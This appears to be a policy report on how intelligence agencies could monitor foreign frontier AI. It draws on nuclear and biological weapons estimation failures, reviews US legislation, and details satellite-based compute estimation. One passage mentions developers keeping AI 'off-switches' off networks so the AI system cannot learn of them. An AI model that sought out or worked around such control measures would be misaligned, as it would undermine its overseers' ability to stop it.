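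In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found that the programme had ended in 1991 and that Iraq had made no organised effort to restart it.

The nuclear judgement depended mainly on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, but the official commission on the failure concluded that Iraq wanted them for conventional rockets, in findings reproduced in OnTheIssues' *Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs* (2005). The agencies had the right explanation available before the war. The Department of Energy, whose staff included centrifuge specialists, and the State Department's analysts both disputed the majority view. A journalist later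 put their objections to Condoleezza Rice, by then Secretary of State, in a television interview that the Carnegie Endowment (2005) quotes.

The judgement that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories was based on even weaker evidence. It came mainly from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom American analysts could not question properly. He later admitted that he had made the story up.

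The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), often called the Robb-Silberman report after the commission's chairmen, found that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements on Iraq's weapons. It blamed poor collection, serious errors of analysis, and a failure to make clear how much of the analysis rested on assumptions. Lord Butler's official British review (2004) found that analysts had overreacted to earlier mistakes. After being surprised in 1991 by how advanced Iraq's programme was, they leaned towards the worst case, and their caveats were lost as the judgements were repeated.

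Walter Slocombe, a member of the American commission, rejected the idea that Iraq was a freak result, or "perfect storm", according to the Wilson Center's *The WMD Commission Report*. The commissioners thought that many of the same weaknesses persisted elsewhere in American intelligence.

### India's two surprises

American intelligence agencies did not warn of India's nuclear tests in 1974 or 1998, though both times they had known for years that India could conduct one. *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) includes documents showing that the CIA was considering the possibility of an Indian weapon as early as 1958.

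Before India's 1974 test, the estimates were close to the truth but not much use. Bollfrass quotes a 1969 British report that predicted six months' warning of an atmospheric test and longer for a full-scale underground one, but added that India could arrange a simple demonstration at short notice and hide the preparations. An American estimate of August 1972 put the chance of a test in the next several years at roughly even, and correctly predicted that India would call it a peaceful explosion. American attention then shifted to other matters.

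In their own review of the 1974 failure, which the National Security Archive describes in *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*, the agencies criticised the "waffling judgments" in the 1972 estimate and found that each part of the system assumed the "other guy" was responsible for getting hard evidence. Bollfrass adds that analysts paid little attention to the few reports that suggested what India intended. They also trusted India not to use plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, though Indian officials had openly said they did not think a peaceful explosion would break the agreement.

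After the surprise, the estimates swung the other way. By October 1974, American analysts thought India would more likely than not build nuclear weapons and might already have begun. India did not decide to build an arsenal until 1989.

In late 1995, satellites photographed what looked like preparations for another test in India. The pictures were "as clear as mud", according to documents published by Burr (2013), and analysts argued over what they meant. The United States pressed India not to test, and India held off. But confronting Indian officials with the evidence also showed them which activities satellites could see. India hid its preparations much better in 1998.

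In 1998, American agencies did not expect India to test a nuclear weapon, even though the party leading its new government had promised to add nuclear weapons to the country's arsenal. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official review, concluded that officials and analysts had assumed the new Indian leaders would weigh the consequences as Americans would. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* quotes the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee calling the episode "a colossal failure". Richelson is less severe, and told DNA for its article *CIA failed to warn of Indian N-tests, and how* that it was partly an American failure and partly a success for Indian secrecy. He also notes strikingly similar problems in the reviews of 1974 and 1998, which suggests that the lessons of 1974 had not lasted.

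### Hidden sites in Libya, Syria and Iran

Libya bought most of its nuclear programme from a smuggling network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had helped build his country's enrichment plant. American and British agencies infiltrated the network, and in October 2003 their governments had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted and searched. Two months later, Libya agreed to give up its programme. Time's *No Holds Barred* reports that the Robb-Silberman commission praised the discovery.

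Montgomery counts Libya as an overestimate. Both views can be right, because an agency could know that Libya had bought centrifuges without knowing whether its engineers could make them work. Montgomery argues that countries which relied heavily on foreign help, including Libya and Iraq, often failed. Khan's career also shows that an agency can watch someone for a long time without grasping the scale of his work. Britain and the United States were watching when he began importing equipment for Pakistan, but they still underestimated Pakistan's progress.

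In Syria, intelligence agencies failed for several years to notice that a reactor was being built. The builders disguised its shape with an outer shell and left out the power lines and heavy security that might have drawn attention. Israel obtained photographs from inside the building and destroyed it in an air strike in September 2007, shortly before the reactor could have started operating. American officials said the following year that they had high confidence it was a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had not found a plant to separate the plutonium. In 2011 the IAEA supported the identification, concluding that the building was very likely a reactor.

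Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow were discovered in time for governments to respond, because neither Fordow nor the main plant at Natanz had started to enrich uranium. An Iranian exile group revealed the Natanz site in August 2002. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran was building a second plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, which their agencies had been watching for some time. Iran had told the IAEA about it a few days earlier, apparently because it knew the plant had been discovered.

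Between these discoveries, an American estimate showed how a carefully qualified document can mislead readers who remember only its headline. It opened by stating that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. A footnote explained that "programme" meant weapon design and secret enrichment, not the declared enrichment work. Governments worried most about the declared work, because the plants could later make material for a bomb. *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions*, a study published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes how the uproar over the opening clause drew attention away from the rest of the estimate.

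### Biopreparat

The Soviet biological weapons programme is probably a closer match to a covert AI project than any of these nuclear cases. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned such weapons but created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it, then expanded its programme through a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat.

Biopreparat did real pharmaceutical work, and its scientists had an ordinary reason to grow dangerous microbes because vaccine research requires it. A fermenter that produces a vaccine can also produce anthrax. Outsiders had no material like plutonium to track, and the quantities of microbes were small enough to destroy before visitors arrived. Satellites could photograph the institutes but not the contents of the flasks inside.

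One accident did partly expose the programme. In the spring of 1979, more than 60 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological facility. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but several respected Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the official explanation plausible. The question stayed open until after the Soviet collapse, when President Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. Meselson then led a study that settled the cause about 15 years after the deaths. It required access to the city, and showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility on a single day.

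The Sverdlovsk facility belonged to the army, so even analysts who explained the accident correctly would have learned little about the supposedly civilian institutes. Western governments learned about the institutes' work mainly from people who had been part of it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a weapons programme far larger than most analysts had believed. Guided by his information, American and British experts visited several of the institutes in January 1991. They saw equipment that made little sense for medical research, but their hosts denied any weapons work and gave a peaceful explanation for each item. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account than Pasechnik's.

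Relying on defectors is risky because they may lie. Pasechnik and Curveball both told Western services about hidden biological weapons programmes that satellites could not confirm, but only Pasechnik was telling the truth. Analysts could check whether other sources agreed and whether the technical details made sense, but they could not settle the matter by taking samples, as inspectors can at a suspected enrichment plant.

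Uncertainty can remain even after a country disarms. Libya opened its nuclear programme to foreign experts after 2003, but the Robb-Silberman commission thought Libya had been less forthcoming about its biological and chemical work, according to The New York Sun's *Libya May Be Hiding Germs, Chemicals, Report Warns*.

### Why the estimates went wrong

Deception played a part in many of these cases. Argentina, for example, was secretly building an enrichment plant. According to a former Argentine official quoted by Bollfrass, when an American attaché asked to see the site, which satellites had photographed, his hosts camouflaged everything and gave him a false tour. The CIA later claimed to have known about the plant since 1981, but the earlier assessments that Bollfrass examined do not mention it.

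A government can also mislead by pretending to have more weapons than it does. Iraq kept its weapons programmes ambiguous before 2003, partly to deter Iran, and foreign analysts took the evasiveness as evidence that it was hiding weapons. An AI company or ministry might also exaggerate its capabilities to impress investors or frighten a rival.

Mirror-imaging is the habit of assuming that foreign leaders think as you do. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) describes how American analysts early in the Cold War projected their own preferences onto Soviet leaders. Bollfrass suspects that American analysts made a similar mistake with India. They were used to competing with the Soviet Union, so they tended to explain India's decisions by the threat from China and gave too little weight to Indian domestic politics. This made them overestimate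 India's progress towards a bomb in the 1960s, and then helped them miss the 1974 test, because China had done nothing new to provoke it. A Western analyst who assumes that every Chinese laboratory shares Silicon Valley's ambitions could go wrong in the same two ways.

Over-correction is hard to avoid because learning from failure also seems to have improved the American estimates around 1960. The difference may lie in what the agencies learned. After the poor forecasts of the 1950s, they set out to collect more information about particular countries. After missing Iraq's programme in 1991, analysts became readier to believe that Iraq was hiding something, which made them less critical of weak evidence. The culture of military intelligence also encouraged overestimates. *Watching the Bear*, a CIA history of the agency's work on the Soviet Union, explains that analysts leaned towards the worst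 plausible case because an underestimate might bring defeat, while an overestimate seemed to cost only some unnecessary defence spending. That reasoning no longer holds if governments may respond to an estimate with an invasion.

Researchers disagree most about political pressure. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) distinguishes direct politicisation, in which officials bully analysts into giving the desired answer, from indirect politicisation, in which officials signal what they hope to hear and will reward. Montgomery believes that policy distorted many of the nuclear estimates. The Robb-Silberman commission found no sign that analysts had distorted the evidence on Iraq, and wrote that they had believed what they told the president. This is good evidence against direct politicisation, but indirect politicisation is harder to rule out because it may change what analysts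 believe. The commission did not examine whether officials had exaggerated the intelligence to justify the war.

Montgomery proposes separating intelligence work from policy. Separation has drawbacks too. The office that failed to notice the Soviet test had cut itself off from almost everyone, and FPRI warns that analysts who withdraw to protect their independence may lose their influence. The commission advised the president to question analysts until it became uncomfortable, and to make them explain what they did not know. This seems the better advice, provided that officials question the conclusions they like just as hard.

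Reliance on one source of evidence weakened both of the main judgements about Iraq, with the tubes in the nuclear case and Curveball in the biological one. Analysts are most likely to rely on one source when other evidence is scarce, so this would be a serious risk if they had to judge a secret AI project from a single engineer's account. A second report helps only if it is independent, because two agencies may appear to confirm each other when both have heard the same story from the same person.

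None of these errors depends on nuclear physics, and all of them could recur with AI. Some other mistakes and doubts did come from the technology, and concerned particular steps in a known process. American agencies missed Iraq's use of electromagnets to enrich uranium because they expected it to use a modern method. They were uncertain about Syria's purpose in building a reactor because a reactor alone cannot produce a usable bomb.

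Physical evidence also made some errors about nuclear programmes easier to correct. Engineers could work out from the dimensions of Iraq's tubes whether they suited a centrifuge, and radioactive debris proved that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. Analysts of biological weapons rarely had such decisive evidence, and waited years for a defector such as Pasechnik. Analysts can get strong evidence about an AI model they can run themselves, but with a model that a laboratory has not released, they would probably be closer to the position of those who studied Biopreparat.

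## Who watches foreign AI today, and what are they asked to find out?

The public instruction for American intelligence agencies to collect information about foreign frontier AI is one sentence long. Most published American law on intelligence and AI deals with the agencies' own use of AI or with protecting American companies from theft. Governments keep their detailed instructions and results secret, so outsiders can work out who is responsible for watching foreign AI but not how well they do it.

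### The American agencies

Several American agencies share the work because each specialises in a kind of source. The CIA recruits human sources, and the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications. The National Reconnaissance Office runs spy satellites and buys most of the government's commercial satellite images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency decides which images analysts need and studies them. The FBI looks for foreign spies inside the United States.

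Friction arises when one agency buys satellite pictures and another analyses them. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) criticises both low funding for commercial pictures and purchases that do not match analysts' stated needs. These problems probably matter for monitoring AI, because commercial satellites can photograph the construction of a large data centre.

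Two civilian departments are also involved. The Department of Commerce licenses exports of AI chips, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models, including Chinese ones. The Department of Energy has its own intelligence office and runs national laboratories with some of the world's largest supercomputers. The department's centrifuge specialists were among those who doubted the majority view of Iraq's aluminium tubes in 2002, which is a good argument for including technical departments in judgements about AI.

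### Instructions from two presidents

President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, issued in October 2024, aimed to keep the United States ahead in AI, use the technology for national security, and make it safer. It gave the National Security Council staff and ODNI 90 days to review the country's intelligence priorities so that agencies would better identify foreign intelligence threats to American AI companies and chipmakers. ODNI also had to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and the most plausible ways a foreign power could disrupt them. A classified annex covered other matters, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI.

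The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published that July, tells US officials to "Prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that may affect national security. The intelligence agencies are supposed to do this with the Department of Energy, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the National Security Council and the White House science office.

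The sentence does not name any countries or companies, set a deadline, or explain when a project becomes important enough to watch. It also puts nobody in charge, although the plan names a lead department for many of its other tasks. All of these tasks are recommendations, so the agencies would normally need more detailed orders, which the government would be unlikely to publish.

Under the plan, the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are also to compare regularly how far the United States, its competitors and its adversaries' security services have adopted AI tools. The results could differ from a comparison of the best models. A country whose models are a year behind might still gain a military advantage if its armed forces use them more widely.

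### What Congress has asked for

The US Congress passes an intelligence authorization act in most years to approve spending and set rules for the intelligence agencies. The act for 2026 became law in December 2025 as part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). None of the four sections in its AI chapter orders the agencies to track foreign AI projects.

The closest is a section on theft, which requires the NSA to write security guidance for protecting advanced AI from foreign governments. As part of this, the NSA must identify which parts of the supply chain or development process would help an adversary make progress if it got access to them. To do that well, the NSA would need some idea of what foreign developers lack.

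Another section requires the agencies to remove the app made by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, from their national security systems. It allows exceptions for research and national security, so analysts could still study the app.

The same act requires much more on biotechnology than on AI. Six agencies must each appoint a senior official for biotechnology, and ODNI's director must plan for enough qualified staff, starting with an exact count of the people who already work on biological threats. The director must also produce a strategy for filling gaps in what the agencies know about Chinese investment in American biotechnology. The act's table of contents also lists a National Intelligence Estimate on China's progress in biotechnology and improvements to an existing requirement to monitor Iran's uranium enrichment. The AI chapter provides for chief AI officers in the agencies, but the tasks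 it gives them concern the agencies' own use of AI. The chapter requires no count of the staff who study foreign AI, no strategy for filling gaps in intelligence and no estimate of China's progress.

The Senate committee approved its bill for 2027 by 14 votes to 3 in May 2026. The bill was still waiting for a vote of the full Senate when the committee published its report on 5 August. The House committee approved a different version in July, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*. The two chambers must agree on one text before it can become law.

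| | Tracking foreign AI | Protecting American AI | The agencies' own use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 act | No direct order in the AI chapter | NSA guidance against theft and sabotage | Chief AI officers, testing standards, sharing of tools between agencies, removal of DeepSeek |
| Senate bill for 2027 | Assessments before exports of AI technology | Three-year trial in which the NSA shares threat information with frontier developers | Reviews and labels for AI used in lethal targeting, guidance on AI agents, research on accidental escalation |
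| House bill for 2027 | None among the main provisions reported | None among the main provisions reported | A chief AI officer for all the agencies, more money for access to frontier models |

The Senate bill's export provision is the most relevant to proliferation. It would require the Director of National Intelligence to send the president and Congress a risk assessment at least 90 days before the Department of Commerce licensed an export of AI technology. The Senate Intelligence Committee wants these assessments to cover advanced chips, the machines that make them, and the weights of American models. Each assessment would address the buyer's dealings with China, the likely uses of the technology, the harm if the buyer passed it on, and how the agencies could check that the buyer kept to the licence. The committee also wants an assessment before the United States joins any AI agreement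 with a foreign government.

American law requires a proliferation assessment before the United States agrees to nuclear cooperation with another country. The committee thinks AI exports should require a similar assessment because a mistaken sale is hard to reverse, and it knows of no formal process that guarantees one. The delay would be a bigger problem for chip sales than for nuclear agreements, which take years to negotiate, because a chip buyer may go to another supplier if it has to wait three extra months. The assessments would also take up the time of analysts who understand AI, and they would concentrate on countries that buy American technology, even though the most worrying projects may be elsewhere.

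The committee's report shows that Congress can say publicly what it wants agencies to watch. In it, the committee asks the Director of National Intelligence to assess how well the agencies collect intelligence on China's plans for the space between the Earth and the Moon, propose improvements, and list the cost for each of the next five years. The published text contains no similar request about Chinese AI laboratories.

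### How much is secret

The absence of a public request does not show that the agencies are neglecting Chinese AI, because Congress puts its most important instructions in classified annexes that only some people in government can read. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* says that secrecy prevents the committees from disclosing many of their funding and policy decisions. The classified spending schedule still has the force of law.

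For 2027, the government requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program, which funds most of the agencies' non-military work. It does not publish how much of this goes to monitoring foreign AI, or how many analysts and satellites are assigned to it.

Even the lawmakers who oversee the agencies complain about what they are shown. The House bill describes a "significant" amount of intelligence funding that does not appear in the budget documents sent to the committees, according to Federal News Network. In the Senate, Martin Heinrich and Ron Wyden voted against the 2027 bill partly because the committee had refused to debate certain classified activities, which they could not describe publicly.

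ODNI's public Annual Threat Assessment gives some of the agencies' conclusions but little of their evidence. The March 2025 edition said that China almost certainly had a national strategy to replace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. It also said that China's military probably planned to use language models to spread false information and support cyber attacks. It cited no sources for either judgement.

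In 2017, China's government published a plan to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, so anyone could have reached much the same view of its ambitions as the assessment did. Readers can't tell from the assessment whether secret intelligence confirmed the plan, added to it, or played no part. The classified version may contain far more, but the public version is better evidence of what the agencies believe than of whether they are right.

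### What people and intercepts can reveal

A satellite can show that a company has built a data centre, but not whether its chips are training a new model, serving customers or standing idle because the software does not work. An engineer at the company, or someone who could read her messages, might know. Either could also reveal that a model had done something dangerous in testing and that managers had decided to conceal it.

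Some information is probably available only from people. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) gives three examples: files on computers with no outside connection, foreign leaders' intentions, and "off-switches" for AI systems. Developers might avoid describing an off-switch on any network to keep it secret from the AI system it was meant to stop. Thomas Mulligan was a CIA officer from 2008 to 2014 and now works at RAND. The CIA's journal published his article, but the views are his own, and he mostly argues for what the agencies should do.

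He expects human sources to become more important for checking intercepts. Suppose officials in a foreign ministry make ten phone calls a day that an intelligence service would want to hear. The ministry could use AI to generate a hundred fake calls in the same voices, with plausible but false content. An agency that recorded all of them could not easily pick out the real ones. A secretary who knew which calls had taken place could tell the agency which recordings were real, even if she didn't know what was said.

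But the officers who recruit such people may not recognise useful information about AI. Mulligan points out that every CIA officer in the field knows to report a conversation about terrorism or the Chinese military. An officer who hears an engineer mention a new source of training data might not realise it is worth reporting. Headquarters can send officers questions on specialised subjects, but this works only if somebody there already knows what to ask.

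His list of subjects that officers should know about includes:

- how well frontier models perform and how securely developers store them
- incidents in which people lost control of an AI system
- evasion of export controls
- new sources of training data
- military uses of AI, and the use of language models in biological warfare

Mulligan wants all officers to learn the basic vocabulary and receive regularly updated questions, with headquarters supplying deeper expertise when they need it. This would be cheap compared with a new satellite. But his experience inside the CIA ended more than a decade ago, and the agency may have trained its officers better since.

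Mulligan also thinks AI researchers may have unusual reasons to become informants. Intelligence officers traditionally appeal to money, ideology, ego or the fear of exposure. Some researchers worry that their own work could be catastrophic, and an appeal to help the United States win a technological race might put them off. Mulligan suggests telling them instead that only the United States can ensure the careful development of AI. That might not convince researchers who know about accidents at American laboratories.

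AI also makes it easier to invent intelligence. Curveball misled American agencies about Iraq without AI, but someone with a plausible job title could now give a language model the names of colleagues and some real details of the organisation, and ask for secrets to sell. The same person could use AI to produce fake documents and photographs, which used to require the help of a professional intelligence service.

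Mulligan also proposes using AI to check sources. One system he cites could distinguish liars from truthful people with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory, but he expects it to do worse in the field. Even with laboratory accuracy, most of its accusations would be false if liars were rare. If 10 of 1,000 informants were lying, and the system was equally accurate with liars and honest people, it would catch nearly all of the liars but also accuse about 20 honest people, making two-thirds of its accusations false. A trained liar, or an honest informant terrified of being caught, might also behave differently from the people in the experiment.

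Meeting a source is also becoming harder. Security services can use AI to search camera footage for a foreign officer's movements, including footage recorded weeks before anyone suspected him. Mulligan argues that this will not make spying impossible, because a camera cannot easily tell an agent who drops a paper cup with a memory card inside from an ordinary litterer. But once the security service knows who the officer is, it can examine every cup he drops. An informant it catches can expect prison at best. The difficulty of meeting sources probably affects the study of Chinese AI more than most subjects, since the sources would live in a country with extensive camera surveillance.

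### Proposals for closer monitoring

IFP's August 2026 report proposes that the CIA, NSA and FBI set up a joint organisation for Chinese technology targets. Their staff would work in one place, with the same leaders, computer systems and access rights. This would let them combine their methods faster. For example, a human source might identify the company that maintains a laboratory's servers, NSA staff could then look for a way into that company's network, and the CIA might use the messages they found to decide whom to try to recruit next. Separate agencies can do this too, but each request for help takes time.

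The targets would include Chinese regulators, chip companies and IT service providers as well as the laboratories. IFP wants the president to order all this in a classified memorandum and agencies to hire private AI specialists to help interpret what they collect.

A second proposal would give analysts of Chinese technology access to all the raw human and signals reporting on these targets. They would use it to warn when a Chinese project posed an imminent risk, companies were evading export controls, or a developer was ignoring its safety commitments. The history of nuclear intelligence gives this some support, since the CIA analysts who missed the first Soviet test had been cut off from the scientific evidence.

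Wider access to raw reports would put sources in more danger. Mulligan recalls Harold Nicholson, a CIA instructor who sold trainees' names to Moscow. If several hundred analysts could read raw reports from an engineer in a Chinese laboratory, any one of them could expose her. Raw reports can also mislead readers who know little about the source. Analysts could get much of the benefit from seeing the full technical content and an honest account of the source's reliability, without details that might identify the person.

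The third proposal is for American agencies to monitor foreign compute unilaterally, which IFP likens to tracking fissile material. The agencies would try to find out where competitors have large numbers of chips and what they use them for, by combining intercepts, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and chip sales records. IFP expects the agencies to be especially important if governments reach an AI agreement before the technology for verifying it is ready.

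The nuclear comparison is incomplete because AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. An intelligence agency that found a suspicious data centre would have no inspectors to alert. It would have to persuade other governments itself, probably without revealing how it knew. Monitoring could still inform American decisions, but other countries would have less reason to accept the results.

IFP's proposals suggest where its researchers think the gaps are, but the agencies may already have such arrangements in secret. In 2021 the CIA announced that it was creating one centre for China and another that would cover technology. The 2026 act has a section on a mission manager for China, the usual title for an official who coordinates several agencies' work on one subject.

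### Britain and the Five Eyes

British law describes the intelligence services' tasks in general terms. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 allows the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), which recruits human sources, and GCHQ, which intercepts communications, to gather information about people abroad in the interests of national security or the country's economic well-being. This covers a foreign AI laboratory, although the Act does not mention AI. Ministers approve more specific priorities in secret.

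Britain publishes some relevant assessments. In May 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of hacking operations more effective over the next two years. The AI Security Institute, a government body outside the intelligence services, tests frontier models and publishes some of the results.

Britain also belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that grew out of a 1946 British-American agreement on signals intelligence. The members share much of what they intercept. This gives the smaller members far more information than they could collect alone, but it also makes the members' judgements less independent of one another. The alliance issued a joint warning about AI in June 2026.

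The Senate's 2027 bill would have ODNI's director work with the other four to improve cooperation with partners in Asia and the Pacific. The bill does not connect this cooperation with AI, but countries such as Japan and South Korea are essential to the chip supply chain. Their customs and company records could help show where chips and chipmaking machines have gone.

### How China watches foreign AI

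China has a large organisation for studying foreign science through open sources. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang described it in a 2021 study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The organisation's central institute, the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, dates from 1956 and belongs to the science ministry. Staff there and at similar institutes collect foreign papers, patents and conference reports, organise them in databases, and analyse them for officials and researchers.

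Hannas and Chang think China values this work more than the United States does. American agencies tend to treat open sources as support for secret reporting, while Chinese officials turn to them first. The Chinese word *qingbao* can mean "information" or "intelligence", so Chinese distinguishes less clearly than English between a research library and an intelligence office. CSET's researchers suggested that the United States create its own national centre for analysing foreign science and technology.

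The two countries also use the results differently. American analysts usually read Chinese AI papers to tell policymakers what China can do. China's institutes do the same with foreign papers, but they also help Chinese engineers learn from foreign work. Most of this is legal and resembles how any good company follows its competitors' publications.

China can probably learn less about the best American models from open sources than it used to. IFP notes that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design and training in 2020, and that Google published detailed results in 2022 on how computing power and data affect a model's abilities. American companies now keep most such information to themselves. That makes gathering it secretly more attractive to a foreign government or company that wants to catch up.

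In China, the Ministry of State Security and parts of the armed forces are the main intelligence services that use such methods. A 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which had access to classified information, says that foreign adversaries have illicitly acquired American AI capabilities, but it published no cases to support this. It wants American developers to report attempts to break into their systems, sabotage their models or use a model's answers to copy its abilities.

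Court cases provide better public evidence, though only about people who were caught. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. Ding had been starting his own AI company in China. His conviction shows that an employee can take valuable AI secrets for China's benefit, but not that a Chinese intelligence service sent him.

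American analysts have an easier time with open sources, because several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights and technical reports. The reports cover only what the companies choose to release.

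## Can large-scale AI computing be seen and counted from outside?

Analysts can follow the construction of a very large data centre from space and usually estimate its electrical power to within about 40 per cent. They know much less about which chips are inside, who uses them and for what.

Analysts can estimate a whole country's computing power by looking for its data centres or by counting the chips it has made, bought and smuggled. They usually give the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power.

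### Measuring a data centre from above

Epoch AI keeps a public map of AI data centres, most of them in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers usually learn of a site from a company announcement, a news story or a social media post, and only then look at satellite pictures. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched pictures of the county for newly cleared land. They recognised the buildings because they had already studied an Amazon site in Indiana.

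A data centre can look like a warehouse from above, so the researchers look for equipment that a warehouse would not need. Cooling units with fans on top stand around the building or on its roof. Backup diesel generators sit in rows along the walls. A nearby substation connects the site to the grid, although in China it is often inside its own building.

Cooling equipment also indicates how much power a site can use, because almost all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat. Epoch estimates cooling capacity by counting the units and their fans, measuring the fans, and applying a formula fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven cooling towers that each had two 5.5-metre fans, this method gave about 210 megawatts (MW) of cooling, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit.

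Few estimates can be checked so neatly. Epoch thinks four out of five of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But it adjusted its formula using some of the same data it used to measure the errors, so the formula may be less accurate at unfamiliar sites. Misidentifying the equipment is a more serious problem. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

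In the United States, analysts can check their estimates against local permits. Data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may give the generators' capacity, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six sources that gave figures between 139 and 190 MW per building, and it settled on 147 MW. Where governments publish no permits, analysts lose some of their best evidence about a site's future size.

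Satellite images are also useful for checking what companies say. In April 2025, Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its new site in Ajman were complete. An image taken earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was still nearing completion in August, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study published by the Federation of American Scientists. The study found satellites much better for following construction at a known site than for finding new sites.

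Epoch's map covered an estimated 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power in November 2025, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported. By early December 2026 the estimate had risen to 46 per cent, but the true figure could be between 30 and 79 per cent because the world total is also an estimate. Much of the rest may be in sites below 100 MW, which attract less attention and may occupy ordinary commercial buildings. Some large sites are also hard to measure. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, though one building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

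Coverage is worse in China. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch's data, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China discloses so little about its computing infrastructure.

### What the pictures leave out

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that shows how much analysts can infer about a Chinese site. Builders began clearing land for three zones in October 2023, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* counts only the two that later had enough cooling for AI chips.

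To judge whether a building was in use, Epoch's researchers looked for parked cars, water vapour above the cooling towers, and coloured smears on the fans. The smears appear because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, and a spinning fan moves in between. By August 2026, three buildings seemed to be running, with 170 MW for computing equipment and computing power equivalent to about 81,000 H100s.

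The estimate of the number of chips depends on several assumptions that pictures cannot confirm. Epoch assumes that Huawei equipped the site with two models of its own Ascend chip. It also assumes that about 76 per cent of the rack space is occupied, a figure reported for the whole Horinger development area. If Huawei's buildings are fuller than that, the site has more computing power than Epoch estimates.

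Observers also can't tell from spinning fans whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. AI developers often rent computing power from other companies under secret contracts, so even knowing who owns a site may not identify who uses it. In *Google Omaha*, Epoch AI can only speculate that Google DeepMind, Google's own AI laboratory, uses the company's Omaha site.

Infrared satellites could help show when a site is busy. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can record heat in patches as small as 3.5 metres across, and FAS expects this to be enough to pick out useful features of a building. A training run might produce steadier heat than answering customers' questions, which rise and fall with the time of day. But an operator can fill the quiet hours with other work, so steady heat would be weak evidence of training.

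### From electricity to computation

Suppose an analyst knows that a site supplies 100 MW to its computing equipment. If all the chips are H100s, and each uses about 1.4 kW including its share of the servers and network, the site can power about 70,000 of them.

The analyst now needs to know how hard they work, because chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose they achieve 40 per cent of their maximum speed, which is about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

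70,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

That is nearly six times what Meta reported using to train Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024. The table shows how the result changes if one assumption at a time is wrong. The chip mixes come from Epoch AI's figures for Horinger and for Colossus 2, a Memphis site that Epoch puts at 946 MW and the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s.

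| What is different | H100-equivalents | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70,000 | 2.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| The chips achieve only 20 per cent of their maximum speed | 70,000 | 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| The 100 MW includes cooling and other building loads | 51,000 | 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| The chips are Huawei's, as at Horinger | 48,000 | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| The chips are newer American ones, as at Colossus 2 | 118,000 | 3.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
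| The developer trains with 8-bit numbers | 70,000 | 4.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

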